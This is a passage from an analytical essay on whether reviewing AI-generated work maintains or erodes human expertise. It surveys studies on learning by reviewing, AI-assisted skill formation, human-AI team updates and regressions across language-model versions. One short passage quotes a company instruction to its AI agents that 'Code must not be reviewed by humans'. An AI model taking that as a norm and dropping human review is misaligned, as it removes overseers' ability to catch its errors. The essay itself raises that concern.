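People have worried about earlier tools too. Plato condemned writing because he thought people would stop using their memories, but few people now think we would be better off without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

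This is a good reason not to assume that every useful tool makes its users less capable. But the research covers pupils and older adults, so it is weak evidence about professionals who stop practising part of their job. The older adults may also have used more technology because their minds were in better shape. The same paper also cites a less favourable study, in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years.

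A calculator also differs from an AI in how it fails. It multiplies the same way every year, so a wrong answer usually means the user pressed the wrong key or chose the wrong calculation. A rough estimate will often reveal the mistake. For example, someone who knows that 19 × 52 is about 1,000 will recheck an answer of 9,880. The user can forget most of her arithmetic and still rely on estimating, because the same check keeps working.

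The analyst can't choose what knowledge to keep so easily. The update changed what she needs to understand from promotion weeks to sold-out weeks. She may well need only a tenth of her old knowledge in any year, but she doesn't know in advance which tenth.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives another reason why AI might break the pattern. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI does the composing too. The paper treats this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. The difference in how the tools fail seems more important for reviewers, because it affects even those whose thinking has not otherwise declined.

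### Can other checks cover the rare failures?

A good reply is that the analyst needn't catch everything herself. The chain can run automatic tests, ask a second AI system to repeat the analysis, try the new price in a few shops first, or call in a specialist.

Suppose the AI makes 100 errors of unfamiliar kinds. In the earlier calculation, the analyst caught 60 of them with her knowledge intact and 20 once it had faded. If a second system then catches 70% of the 80 she misses after her knowledge has faded, the total rises to 76, more than the 60 she caught alone at her best. But if the second system has the same blind spots as the first AI and catches only 10% of those 80, the total is 28. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that a second check helps much only if it fails on different things from the first AI.

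Developers already use such checks. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 55% of those asked had run several AI reviews on the same change or seen others do it, and they rated it among the most helpful ways to use AI in reviewing. However, some interviewees said the extra reviews sometimes found the same problems again, and 54% of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

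Automated tests have a different weakness. As Osmani puts it, "you can't write a test for behavior you haven't thought to specify". His example is a program in which items turn completely transparent when a user drags them across the screen. Nobody tests for that because nobody thinks it could happen. A fuller description of what the program should do helps only partly, because a description that settled every detail would more or less be the program.

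Trying the price in five shops can reveal a mistake nobody foresaw, because lost profit will show up in the results whatever caused it. This kind of trial only works when results arrive quickly and failure does little harm. A lawyer, for example, can't test a contract on a few small disputes before the client signs it.

Specialists can investigate a failure that nobody foresaw, but only if they maintain their skills. The chain would need to keep a few people building analyses from scratch, so fewer people would need production skill, but some still would. Somebody also has to notice when a specialist is needed. Having a specialist rebuild a random sample of analyses every month would be safer than waiting for an analyst to become suspicious.

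A few companies want to remove the human reviewer. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If that works, it hardly matters whether reviewing maintains reviewers' expertise. But the people who design the remaining checks still need to know what could go wrong, and they need some way to learn it.

### Four questions in dispute

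The three views give different answers to four questions:

| | Reviewing erodes expertise | Reviewing maintains it | The needed skill has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does checking exercise the knowledge used in producing? | Only a small part of it | Most of it | Enough of it to keep judgement sound |
| Do reviewers catch novel failures? | Less and less often | Yes, because they stay in practice | Often enough, with help from other checks |
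| Do working professionals lose unaided skill? | Yes, eventually including evaluation skill | Not much | They lose production skill but keep evaluation skill |
| Would they notice? | Not until the AI fails in a new way | Yes, because ordinary reviews would become harder | They would notice any loss that mattered |

People can combine these answers. For example, someone could think that reviewing exercises most of an analyst's knowledge but that she still misses novel failures because she trusts the AI too much. Finding that professionals do worse without AI wouldn't settle the question, since people who hold the third view would expect a drop in production skill alone.

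The way someone reviews may change all four answers. If the analyst writes down her own estimate of how customers will react to a higher price before she opens the AI's analysis, she does part of her old job every time, and she has to work out why whenever the two estimates differ. If she opens the AI's analysis first and goes straight to the promotion weeks, she does neither, though her employer would call both approaches reviewing.

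## Whether checking work exercises the same knowledge as producing it

A test score after a year of reviewing can't settle whether reviewing maintains or erodes expertise, because both claims depend on what the person would have scored after a different year. If the pricing analyst reviews for a year and then answers 70% of the questions correctly on a test without AI, someone who thinks reviewing erodes expertise can point to the 30% she got wrong, and someone who thinks it maintains expertise can reply that she would have scored 50% after a year away from pricing.

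### Measuring what practice leaves behind

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a way to make such comparisons for fact-checking with AI help. He wants to know how well people who ask an AI system whether a claim is true will later judge new claims without it.

His *Epistemic Transfer Effect* compares two kinds of earlier practice. Researchers assign people to one kind or the other at random, wait a week or two, and then test everyone without AI on claims they have never seen:

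Epistemic Transfer Effect = later unaided accuracy after practice A − later unaided accuracy after practice B

The claims have to be new so that people can't just remember the answers. The wait matters because some of what people pick up in a practice session soon fades.

His other measure, *Tool-Removal Cost*, is about how much the tool helps at the moment:

Tool-Removal Cost = accuracy now with the tool − accuracy now without it

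A person can have a high Tool-Removal Cost without having lost any skill. For example, someone who can't read Polish has a high Tool-Removal Cost the first time she opens a translation app.

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later judge 70% of new claims correctly without AI if they practised with it, 70% if they practised alone, and 60% if they did an unrelated activity. The Epistemic Transfer Effect of practising with AI is therefore zero compared with practising alone, and +10 points compared with not practising. Having the AI available adds 20 points, so the Tool-Removal Cost is 20 points. Trattner calls this combination "verification on loan" relative to practising alone, because the AI helps people while they have it but leaves them no better at judging claims than practising alone would have.

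If the people who practised alone had instead reached 80%, AI practice would come out 10 points worse than unaided practice and 10 points better than none. People could then cite the same study as evidence that AI erodes judgement or that it builds it. "Erodes" also implies that people got worse, but we don't know where they started. The AI group would have lost 5 points if everyone began at 75%, but gained 10 if everyone began at 60%, which is still less than the group that practised alone would have gained.

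A comparison group that doesn't practise matters more in studies of experts than in studies of beginners. Beginners who don't practise stay at roughly the same level, but experts who don't practise get rusty. Reviewing could therefore slow an expert's decline without stopping it, and a study that compared reviewers only with their own earlier scores would miss this benefit.

Tool-Removal Cost is also easy to measure badly. Trattner describes a study in which 552 US adults judged health claims. In one of the groups with AI, people were right 88.6% of the time while they could see the AI's answer and 69.2% of the time once they couldn't. But everyone had the AI for the first four claims and lost it for the last four, so tiredness could explain part of the drop, or practice could have hidden part of it. To separate these effects from the effect of losing the AI, researchers have to randomize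 which claims come with AI help. Many studies of AI and skill use the same fixed order, testing people without the AI only after they have used it.

### Comparing reviewers with people who still build

Trattner's fact-checkers use an AI to check other people's claims, whereas the analyst checks the AI's own work. His design needs different practice groups to test whether that kind of checking maintains or erodes her expertise.

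Suppose the chain has 90 analysts who all used to build their own analyses. For six months, 30 of them go on building without AI, 30 review the AI's analyses, and 30 move to unrelated work. Afterwards they all take two unaided tests. In one, they build an analysis from raw sales records. In the other, they judge finished analyses, some containing mistakes made by people or by an AI system they have never used. Everyone scored 80% on both tests at the start. The later scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

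| Test | Built analyses | Reviewed AI analyses | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building from raw data | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| Judging finished analyses | 80% | 78% | 65% |

On the building test, the reviewers score 15 points below the builders and only 5 above the people who did neither, so reviewing exercised little of what building requires. On the judging test, they score 2 points below the builders and 13 above those who did neither. This would fit the view that reviewers lose skill at producing work but keep their skill at judging it. The strong version of the erosion argument would look right if the reviewers had scored 66% at judging, while a score of 79% on both tests would have meant that reviewing is almost as good as building.

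The chain would have to decide whether to give both groups the same hours or the same number of cases. Reviewers would see far more cases in the same hours, but would get very little practice time from the same number of cases. Equal hours seems the fairer comparison for an employer, since its reviewers review all day. But if the reviewers did well, we wouldn't know whether they learned a lot from each case or just saw a lot of cases.

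The AI in the trial also has to make mistakes, and the researchers have to know what they are. Trattner points out that researchers can't learn how people handle an assistant's mistakes by testing one that is always correct. The chain would also have to decide whether to tell reviewers about errors they missed. If it did, we would learn little about offices where reviewers don't get this feedback.

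Finally, the 2-point gap in the table doesn't prove that the groups are equally good. With only 30 people in each group, the true gap might easily be 10 points. Trattner wants researchers to state in advance the largest difference they would treat as none, and to claim equality only if the whole range of plausible values falls within that limit. Otherwise, a finding of "no significant difference" looks like evidence in favor of reviewing when the study may have been too small to detect a loss.

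### Students who learn by reviewing

The studies closest to this trial come from classrooms, mostly from before AI could do the work. *To Give Is Better Than to Receive* (Lundstrom and Baker, 2009) followed 91 students in nine English writing classes at a US university's language institute. Some students commented on anonymous essays and got no comments from classmates in return. The others learned to use classmates' comments on their own essays but reviewed nobody's work. In writing samples from the start and end of the term, the reviewers' own writing improved more.

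This is evidence that practice at evaluating can transfer to producing. However, all the students were taking writing classes, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone reviews but no longer writes. The less proficient reviewers also gained more than the proficient ones. If that pattern extends to professionals, the analyst has less to gain than a student.

Cho and MacArthur (2011) came closer to testing reviewing by itself in *Learning by Reviewing*. They randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to review other students' papers, to read papers without reviewing them, or to do neither, before the students wrote papers of their own. The reviewers wrote better papers than the readers did, so assessing and commenting on the papers seems to have helped more than reading alone. But no group spent the time writing a practice paper, so we can't tell whether reviewing was better or worse practice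 than writing.

*Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) reports an experiment that compared solving problems with correcting errors in worked solutions. In it, 390 middle-school pupils studied decimals with a computer program. One group solved problems and explained their solutions. The other group got the same problems with worked solutions that contained errors, and had to find, explain and fix the errors. The program told both groups whether their answers were right.

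Pupils who had corrected errors and pupils who had solved problems did equally well on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, those who had corrected errors had gained more, by about a third of a standard deviation, which means the average pupil in that group gained more than about 63% of the pupils who had solved problems. An earlier, smaller study found the same pattern.

This is the best evidence that checking can exercise as much knowledge as producing, and perhaps more. But the checking was demanding. The program prompted pupils to look for an error and explain it, and showed them whether they had got it right. The analyst doesn't know whether the work in front of her contains an error, and may never find out. The pupils were also learning decimals, so the study is about acquiring a skill rather than keeping one.

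### The advantage of producing an answer yourself

A well-known finding about memory, the generation effect, seems to favour producing work over checking it. In the experiments in *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978), people either read a pair of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw the first word and only the opening letter of the second, and had to supply the rest. They later remembered the words they had supplied better than the words they had read. *The Generation Effect: A Meta-Analytic Review* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2007) pooled 86 studies and found an average advantage of 0.4 standard deviations.

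These experiments support the erosion argument's claim that producing exercises more knowledge than reviewing. But remembering a word is very different from estimating how customers respond to prices. Most of the experiments also didn't test the ability the analyst needs to keep, which is doing and judging new analyses rather than remembering last March's.

The experiments also compare producing with reading, but a reviewer may do more than read. The analyst produces an explanation and often a new estimate when she rejects an analysis, but she may do little more than read one she approves. The pupils who corrected decimals did better than the generation effect would suggest because they, too, had to produce something each time.

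If this is right, a reviewer gets less practice as the AI improves, much as Bainbridge's operators did with reliable plants. Suppose she reviews 50 analyses a week and the AI gets 5% of them wrong. If she catches every error, she corrects two or three analyses a week, about as many as she used to build. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, she corrects about one a month and loses most of the practice, though her job title and daily routine stay the same.

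### Giving students faulty AI code

One way to keep reviewers in practice is to plant errors for them to find. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues did this in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland (*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, 2026). Students described in plain English what a program should do, and an AI model wrote the code. The platform then ran hidden tests on the code and showed it to the student unchanged if it failed. If it passed, the platform had the same model add a small, realistic bug, such as counting every negative number twice, before showing it to the student.

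Asking the AI for another attempt usually produced another bug, so most students had to repair the code themselves at some point. The platform warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes but didn't identify the deliberate bugs. The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students.

When the first code a student saw contained a planted bug, the student edited it next 68% of the time, against 45% when the AI had made the mistake by itself. About 90% of first responses to a planted bug succeeded, compared with 51% for the AI's own mistakes. The median repair changed 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for the AI's own mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues point out that the difference is partly due to the design, because the platform only planted bugs in code that had been correct.

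Afterwards, many students said that the exercise had helped them understand code and practise debugging. One compared it to chess puzzles, which help players spot tactics in real games. Another valued the chance to fix errors "that i would maybe not encounter coding by myself", a chance that writing code doesn't easily provide. But about 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than code from an AI, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

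These reflections show that the work felt like practice. Pădurean and colleagues didn't test the students' skills before and after, and had no comparison group that wrote the programs by hand, so the study can't show how much anyone learned. They call such a test an important next step.

When the students' code failed, the platform showed them the failed test, so they knew that something was wrong and had a clue about where. They practised repairing errors more than detecting them. Many reviewers, like the analyst who fails to notice the sold-out weeks, get no message that something is wrong.

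Beginners struggle to understand code written by AI. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 programming beginners short functions written by an AI model, half of them incorrect. The students had to predict what each function would output for three inputs, which requires following the code step by step. They succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. Unfamiliar Python syntax and automation bias were among the obstacles.

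The model was an early one, but the difficulty depended on the readers as much as on the code. Someone who can't follow a program can't get much practice at judging it. Reviewing may therefore do less for the new hire who never built a pricing analysis than for the analyst, who knows what each step is supposed to do. Zi and colleagues measured only how well students understood the code at the time and didn't test whether they learned anything from reading it.

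### Four weeks of judging news with AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) measured people's unaided judgement of news over a month. Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged alone whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

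The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points on average. But people's accuracy without it, measured at the end of each session, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop was on fake items, and people remained about as good at recognising real news.

Accuracy at the start of each session is weaker evidence of erosion. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the fall could be due to chance. The starting score is the better guide to lasting skill, because by then people had gone two weeks without the chatbot. The score at the end of each session came after a long conversation with it, when people might have been tired or waiting to be told the answer. Rani and colleagues suggest similar explanations, and think people partly recovered between sessions.

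The study also had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so nobody can calculate an Epistemic Transfer Effect from these data. People might have done worse by the third session even without AI, because they were bored or because the later items happened to be harder. The analysis covers 67 of the 105 people recruited.

The task also differed from reviewing AI output. Participants judged finished work, so the study did measure something like evaluation skill, but the work was by other people, and the AI steered participants towards the correct verdict. When their first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. Their position was much like that of a reviewer who accepts a second AI's verdict on the first AI's work, and unlike that of an analyst who has to reach her own verdict.

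### What studies of AI assistance can add

A much larger body of research compares people who have AI help with people who don't. Some of those with AI presumably read its output carefully and corrected it, while others copied it. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that this makes the results hard to apply, because researchers can assign the kind of help someone gets, but that person decides how much of the planning, generating, verifying and correcting to do. For example, people may check every line of a complete answer or follow hints without thinking.

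Reviewing here means that the AI generates the work and the person verifies and corrects it. Fan found three experiments that randomised the kind of help and several that randomised access to AI, but none that randomised how the thinking was divided between the person and the AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to reviewers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. The engineers, whom InfoQ (2026) describes as mostly junior, used Python regularly but had never used Trio. They then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had learned. Those who had used an AI assistant for the tasks averaged 50%, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due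 to chance.

The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. Anthropic explains that the researchers chose these skills because people need them to oversee AI-written code. The quiz was therefore closer to a test of evaluating code than of writing it. People who had written code themselves did better, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. This is the best evidence that, when people are learning an unfamiliar tool, producing work helps them learn to judge it.

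Shen and Tamkin's study is weaker evidence about reviewing, because the AI group had an assistant but weren't told to act as reviewers. Those who handed the coding or debugging over to the AI scored far below those who stayed mentally involved. That would be encouraging for careful reviewers, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the groups were small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect was concentrated. The engineers also chose how to use the AI, and those who delegated may already have cared less about learning Trio.

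The participants were professional programmers but beginners at Trio, which the quiz tested. The study measures how well people form a skill with AI, so it provides little evidence about whether an engineer with ten years of Trio experience would lose any of that skill by reviewing AI output.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments with simpler tasks. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

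Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they mainly dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone with GPT-5 could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants.

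The researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people by giving everyone a short test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank but was still statistically significant, with the AI group solving 71% of the last three problems and the others 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of these problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could have been chance. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the others about 83%, so some of the small remaining gap reflects less willingness to try. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a similar pattern, with the AI group scoring 76% and the others 89%.

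How people used the AI seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. But people again chose how to use the AI, so the groups could have differed in how much they cared about the task. A difference in ability is less likely, because they had done about equally well on the earlier test.

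Liu and colleagues gave the AI the correct solution to every problem, so participants had no AI errors to catch and weren't doing the kind of review that matters for the analyst. They also earned the same whether or not their answers were right. They took the unaided test immediately after practicing for no more than 15 minutes, and the researchers say they can't tell how long the effect lasts.

Fan also reviews experiments that tested people after longer delays. In one, people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied traditionally. In another, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. For people who had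 used it to write text, the gains disappeared once they lost access.

Another favourable result involves a task closer to the pricing analyst's work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina were asked to answer an email from an imaginary boss, some with an AI assistant. They had to read several sources, diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Straight afterwards, everyone had to state the root cause of the problem and recall details without AI.

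The people who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better. People who used AI heavily and also put sustained effort into the task scored substantially higher on the follow-up. This suggests that someone can let an AI do much of the writing and still understand the case. But the follow-up covered the same business problem, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would have diagnosed a new one any better.

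Results from other tasks differ. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although participants chose whether to ask. In a study of 275 people reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), two AI assistants raised scores on an exercise but made practically no difference on a supervised test without AI.

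In an experiment with 968 people, participants practised writing empathic messages while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them, a reversal of the usual division of labour. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, one of the largest gains in Fan's review. No group in Fan's account practised by evaluating AI-written messages, so we can't say how reviewing would have compared.

### No direct test among experts

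No published experiment seems to have assigned experts either to review AI work or to produce the same kind of work themselves, and then tested both groups without AI. The studies tabulated in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a survey of work from 2023 to 2026, all compare AI access with no AI. Such an experiment could still exist, perhaps in a profession where people don't describe it as a study of AI or learning.

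Results from students could overstate or understate how much reviewing helps experts. Students gain from reviewing partly because they see methods and mistakes that are new to them, and an expert has already seen many of these. But an expert can reason about a flawed analysis that a beginner can't follow. She is also maintaining knowledge she already has, which may take less practice than learning it did. We can't tell how much less from the results for Shen and Tamkin's engineers or McLaren's pupils.

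I don't think the classroom evidence shows that every hour of reviewing counts as practice, because the pupils and students who learned from checking had to find faults, explain them or suggest improvements. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they break problems down less, use debugging tools less and read documentation less often. The study recorded their perceptions and didn't test their skills. But it also suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant, contrary to the common prediction that engineers will read more code as they write less. An engineer who neither writes the code nor reads it closely is more like the analysts who moved to unrelated work than like those who spent six months reviewing.

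## What happens when the AI makes errors its reviewers have not seen before

People who think reviewing erodes expertise expect a reviewer to miss more mistakes after the AI is updated, because her model of its errors no longer fits. This is hard to test on working analysts because they have some knowledge of pricing as well as a model of the AI's errors. In 2019, a team of computer scientists avoided this problem by inventing a task in which nobody could have expertise.

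### Learning when an AI is wrong

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people playing a web game set on an assembly line. In each round, an object such as a blue square appears, and an AI called Marvin recommends labelling it "defective" or "not defective". The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right label. The game then shows what the player earned.

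The true labels were random, so players could not learn to recognise a defective object through practice. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, so players could learn when to distrust Marvin. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

Accepting a right answer earned $0.04 and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. Computing earned nothing, to represent the cost of doing the work oneself. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would earn, on average:

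0.8 × $0.04 − 0.2 × $0.16 = $0.032 − $0.032 = $0

Always computing also earns zero. A player who knew Marvin's rule perfectly would accept the 80% of answers that were right and compute the rest, earning an average of $0.032 per object, or $2.40 over 75 objects. Players needed a model of the AI's errors to consistently earn more than zero.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2019), by the same team, described how players built one. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to compute small red circles but went on accepting small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones after more losses, then made a mistake on a red one again. After about 45 rounds, she worked out that the colour didn't matter, and she made far fewer mistakes from then on.

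Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule (red squares) than when they followed two (red squares and small circles). They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. A pricing analysis has many more features than a coloured shape, so the analyst's model of her AI's errors is probably much rougher than a player's model of Marvin's.

### What the update did

In the experiment on updates, the game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small ones. For others, the updated Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right.

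Players whose update only removed errors earned more than players who had no update. Those whose update introduced new errors earned less than the no-update group, even though their AI had become more accurate, but their results recovered as they learned the new rule.

An extreme case shows why a better AI can do so much damage. Suppose a player knows the old rule perfectly, and after the update all of Marvin's errors fall on objects she trusts it with. Out of 100 objects, she still computes the 20 that used to be wrong. She accepts the other 80, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong:

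65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20

Before the update, she earned $3.20 per 100 objects. Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted everything would now earn $1.00. For a while, she earns less than that because she still relies on her knowledge of the old errors.

This is good evidence for part of the erosion argument. People can perform well by learning where an AI errs, and that ability can fail when the AI's errors change. But the experiment can't show what would happen to someone who also understood the task, because it gave players nothing to understand. The pricing analyst might notice the problem with the sold-out weeks the first time it appears, but Bansal and colleagues' players had no similar way to spot a new kind of error.

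The recovery may also be easier in the game than at work. Players saw the result of every decision immediately, and the "compute" button never failed. The analyst may wait weeks for sales figures, and if she can no longer build an analysis herself, she has no equally reliable tool to do it for her.

The players were crowd workers recruited online. In the *Beyond Accuracy* experiments, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which would also have removed some who were trying but learned slowly. Marvin, the AI the players worked with, gave yes-or-no answers and made mistakes according to a fixed rule, whereas a language model can write a ten-page report with one bad assumption in it.

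*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites Bansal's work as an example of research on simple tools that may not carry over to generative AI. In the paper's experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Bids averaged $0.27 among participants who had seen one failure and $0.21 among those who had seen five.

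If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a turn with it was worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. People lowered their bids, but by less than the tool's record suggested, although their success also depended on how well they wrote prompts. Failures on simple diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. The study measured how much people relied on the tool overall, so it doesn't show how well they learn which particular jobs an AI will get wrong. The erosion argument assumes that they do learn this well over months of reviewing.

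### Measuring how much an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how far an update preserves what used to work:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The score is 1 if the new version still gets right everything the old version got right, and 0 if it gets all of that wrong.

Even a high compatibility score can leave a reviewer with mostly new errors. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 analyses right, and a new version gets 85 right: 68 of the original 80 and 17 of the other 20. The new version's compatibility score is 68/80, or 0.85, but 12 of its 15 errors are on analyses that the old version got right.

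Unfamiliar errors matter more when they occur in cases where the reviewer has learned to trust the AI. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors are on elderly patients. A doctor who had always checked elderly patients herself would catch these errors.

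To see whether ordinary training produces compatible updates, the researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000 and compared the two. For a simple statistical model predicting deaths in hospital, the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version had predicted correctly. The new version was still better overall by the researchers' measure.

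That measure was the area under the ROC curve, which rose from 0.68 to 0.77. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so it can rise without the model getting more cases right. With a score of 0.40, the new version can be as accurate as the old one only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. The 0.40 was also the lowest of six scores. A neural network trained on the same hospital data scored 0.76, and the other four scores, for predicting reoffending and unpaid loans, ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. These scores may exaggerate the usual disruption, because going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most routine updates make.

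*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the full paper on this work, proposes that developers reduce new errors by penalising them during training. In the simplest version, a mistake on an example that the old model got right counts for more than a mistake on one it got wrong. The researchers found that developers could make the new model somewhat more compatible with the old one while losing little accuracy, but that going further reduced accuracy much more.

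### Whether language-model updates do the same

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured the problem across five updates to language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the new versions missed 24.7% to 29.3% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly, which gives compatibility scores of about 0.71 to 0.75. Average accuracy rose in four of the five updates.

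For example, of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly, Qwen3 got 365 wrong. Qwen3 also correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed, so accuracy on the full set of 3,000 rose by only 2.1 percentage points. Someone who saw only the average would think little had changed.

The losses varied a lot with the task. The same Qwen update turned only 2.6% of correct answers into wrong ones on school-level maths problems, where the old version already did well. On two sets of programming tasks, the five updates turned between 10% and 25% of correct answers into wrong ones.

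In one of the maths problems that the new version got wrong, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old version correctly calculated $7,425 for the week. The new version gave $2,925, the answer if you count one weekday instead of five. Anyone who checked the sum could find this mistake, but a reviewer might have stopped checking such sums because the old version got them right.

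When an update breaks an answer the AI used to get right, the new error may still be of a kind reviewers have seen before. An AI that used to get some long calculations wrong may now get different ones wrong, and a reviewer who is wary of all long calculations is no worse off. Sheng and Lu's results suggest that this happens more in some fields than in others. On the multiple-choice questions, the answers that broke were mostly ones where the old model had been unsure. On programming tasks, the old model's confidence was a much weaker guide to which answers would break, and in some updates it was no better than chance.

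Their study took one answer from each version, so some of the changes may have come from questions that the models answer inconsistently. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced this problem by asking each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. He counted a question as worse only if the drop in correct answers was larger than the models' ordinary variation between attempts would explain.

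By this stricter test, 10.3% of questions got worse between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and 11.0% got better. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 12.7% got worse and 15.3% got better. Sheng and Lu tested the same two updates, and their losses were very similar, at 9.2% and 12.2% of all questions. But the two studies disagree on whether Llama's average accuracy rose or fell, probably because they used different question samples and settings. A reviewer can learn very little about an update from a change of a point or two in the average.

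Cacioli also found that the losses clustered by subject. Llama got worse at physics while improving in law, economics and psychology. Qwen got worse at law while improving in physics, economics and psychology. A decline across a whole subject is closer to what would hurt a reviewer, because she may have learned to trust the AI in that subject. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many declines as he observed.

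Both studies tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest came out in April 2025. Larger models may break fewer cases, as the low rate on easy maths suggests. But older evidence suggests that large commercial models can also change sharply. Cacioli cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

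Software can't yet reliably warn a reviewer which answers an update has broken. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence and how much its output differed from the old model's, and none worked best everywhere. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. With the better warning sign, this caught between 29% and 40% of the broken answers in the three cases they report. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one case, because the old model also got some of the questions sent back to it wrong.

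Reviewers could face such changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, reported in 2026 that 17 models had led its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days from March 2023. An employer that always wanted the leading model would have switched about seven times a year. However, few employers replace their AI every time another model takes the lead, and some of the leads were within the margin of error.

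The analyst would have little time to learn each system. If she reviews 50 analyses a week and the AI gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 17 or 18 errors in seven weeks, and she may never hear about some of them. She might not build up the detailed model of the AI's errors described in the erosion argument. Frequent updates could even protect her expertise by forcing her to keep reasoning about pricing. The danger is greatest if an AI stays the same long enough for her to rely on its usual behavior and then changes.

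### Experts who were shown wrong answers

Professionals, unlike the players in Bansal and colleagues' study, can use their own knowledge to catch an unexpected error. In several experiments, researchers deliberately gave professionals wrong AI answers or a task that the AI handled badly.

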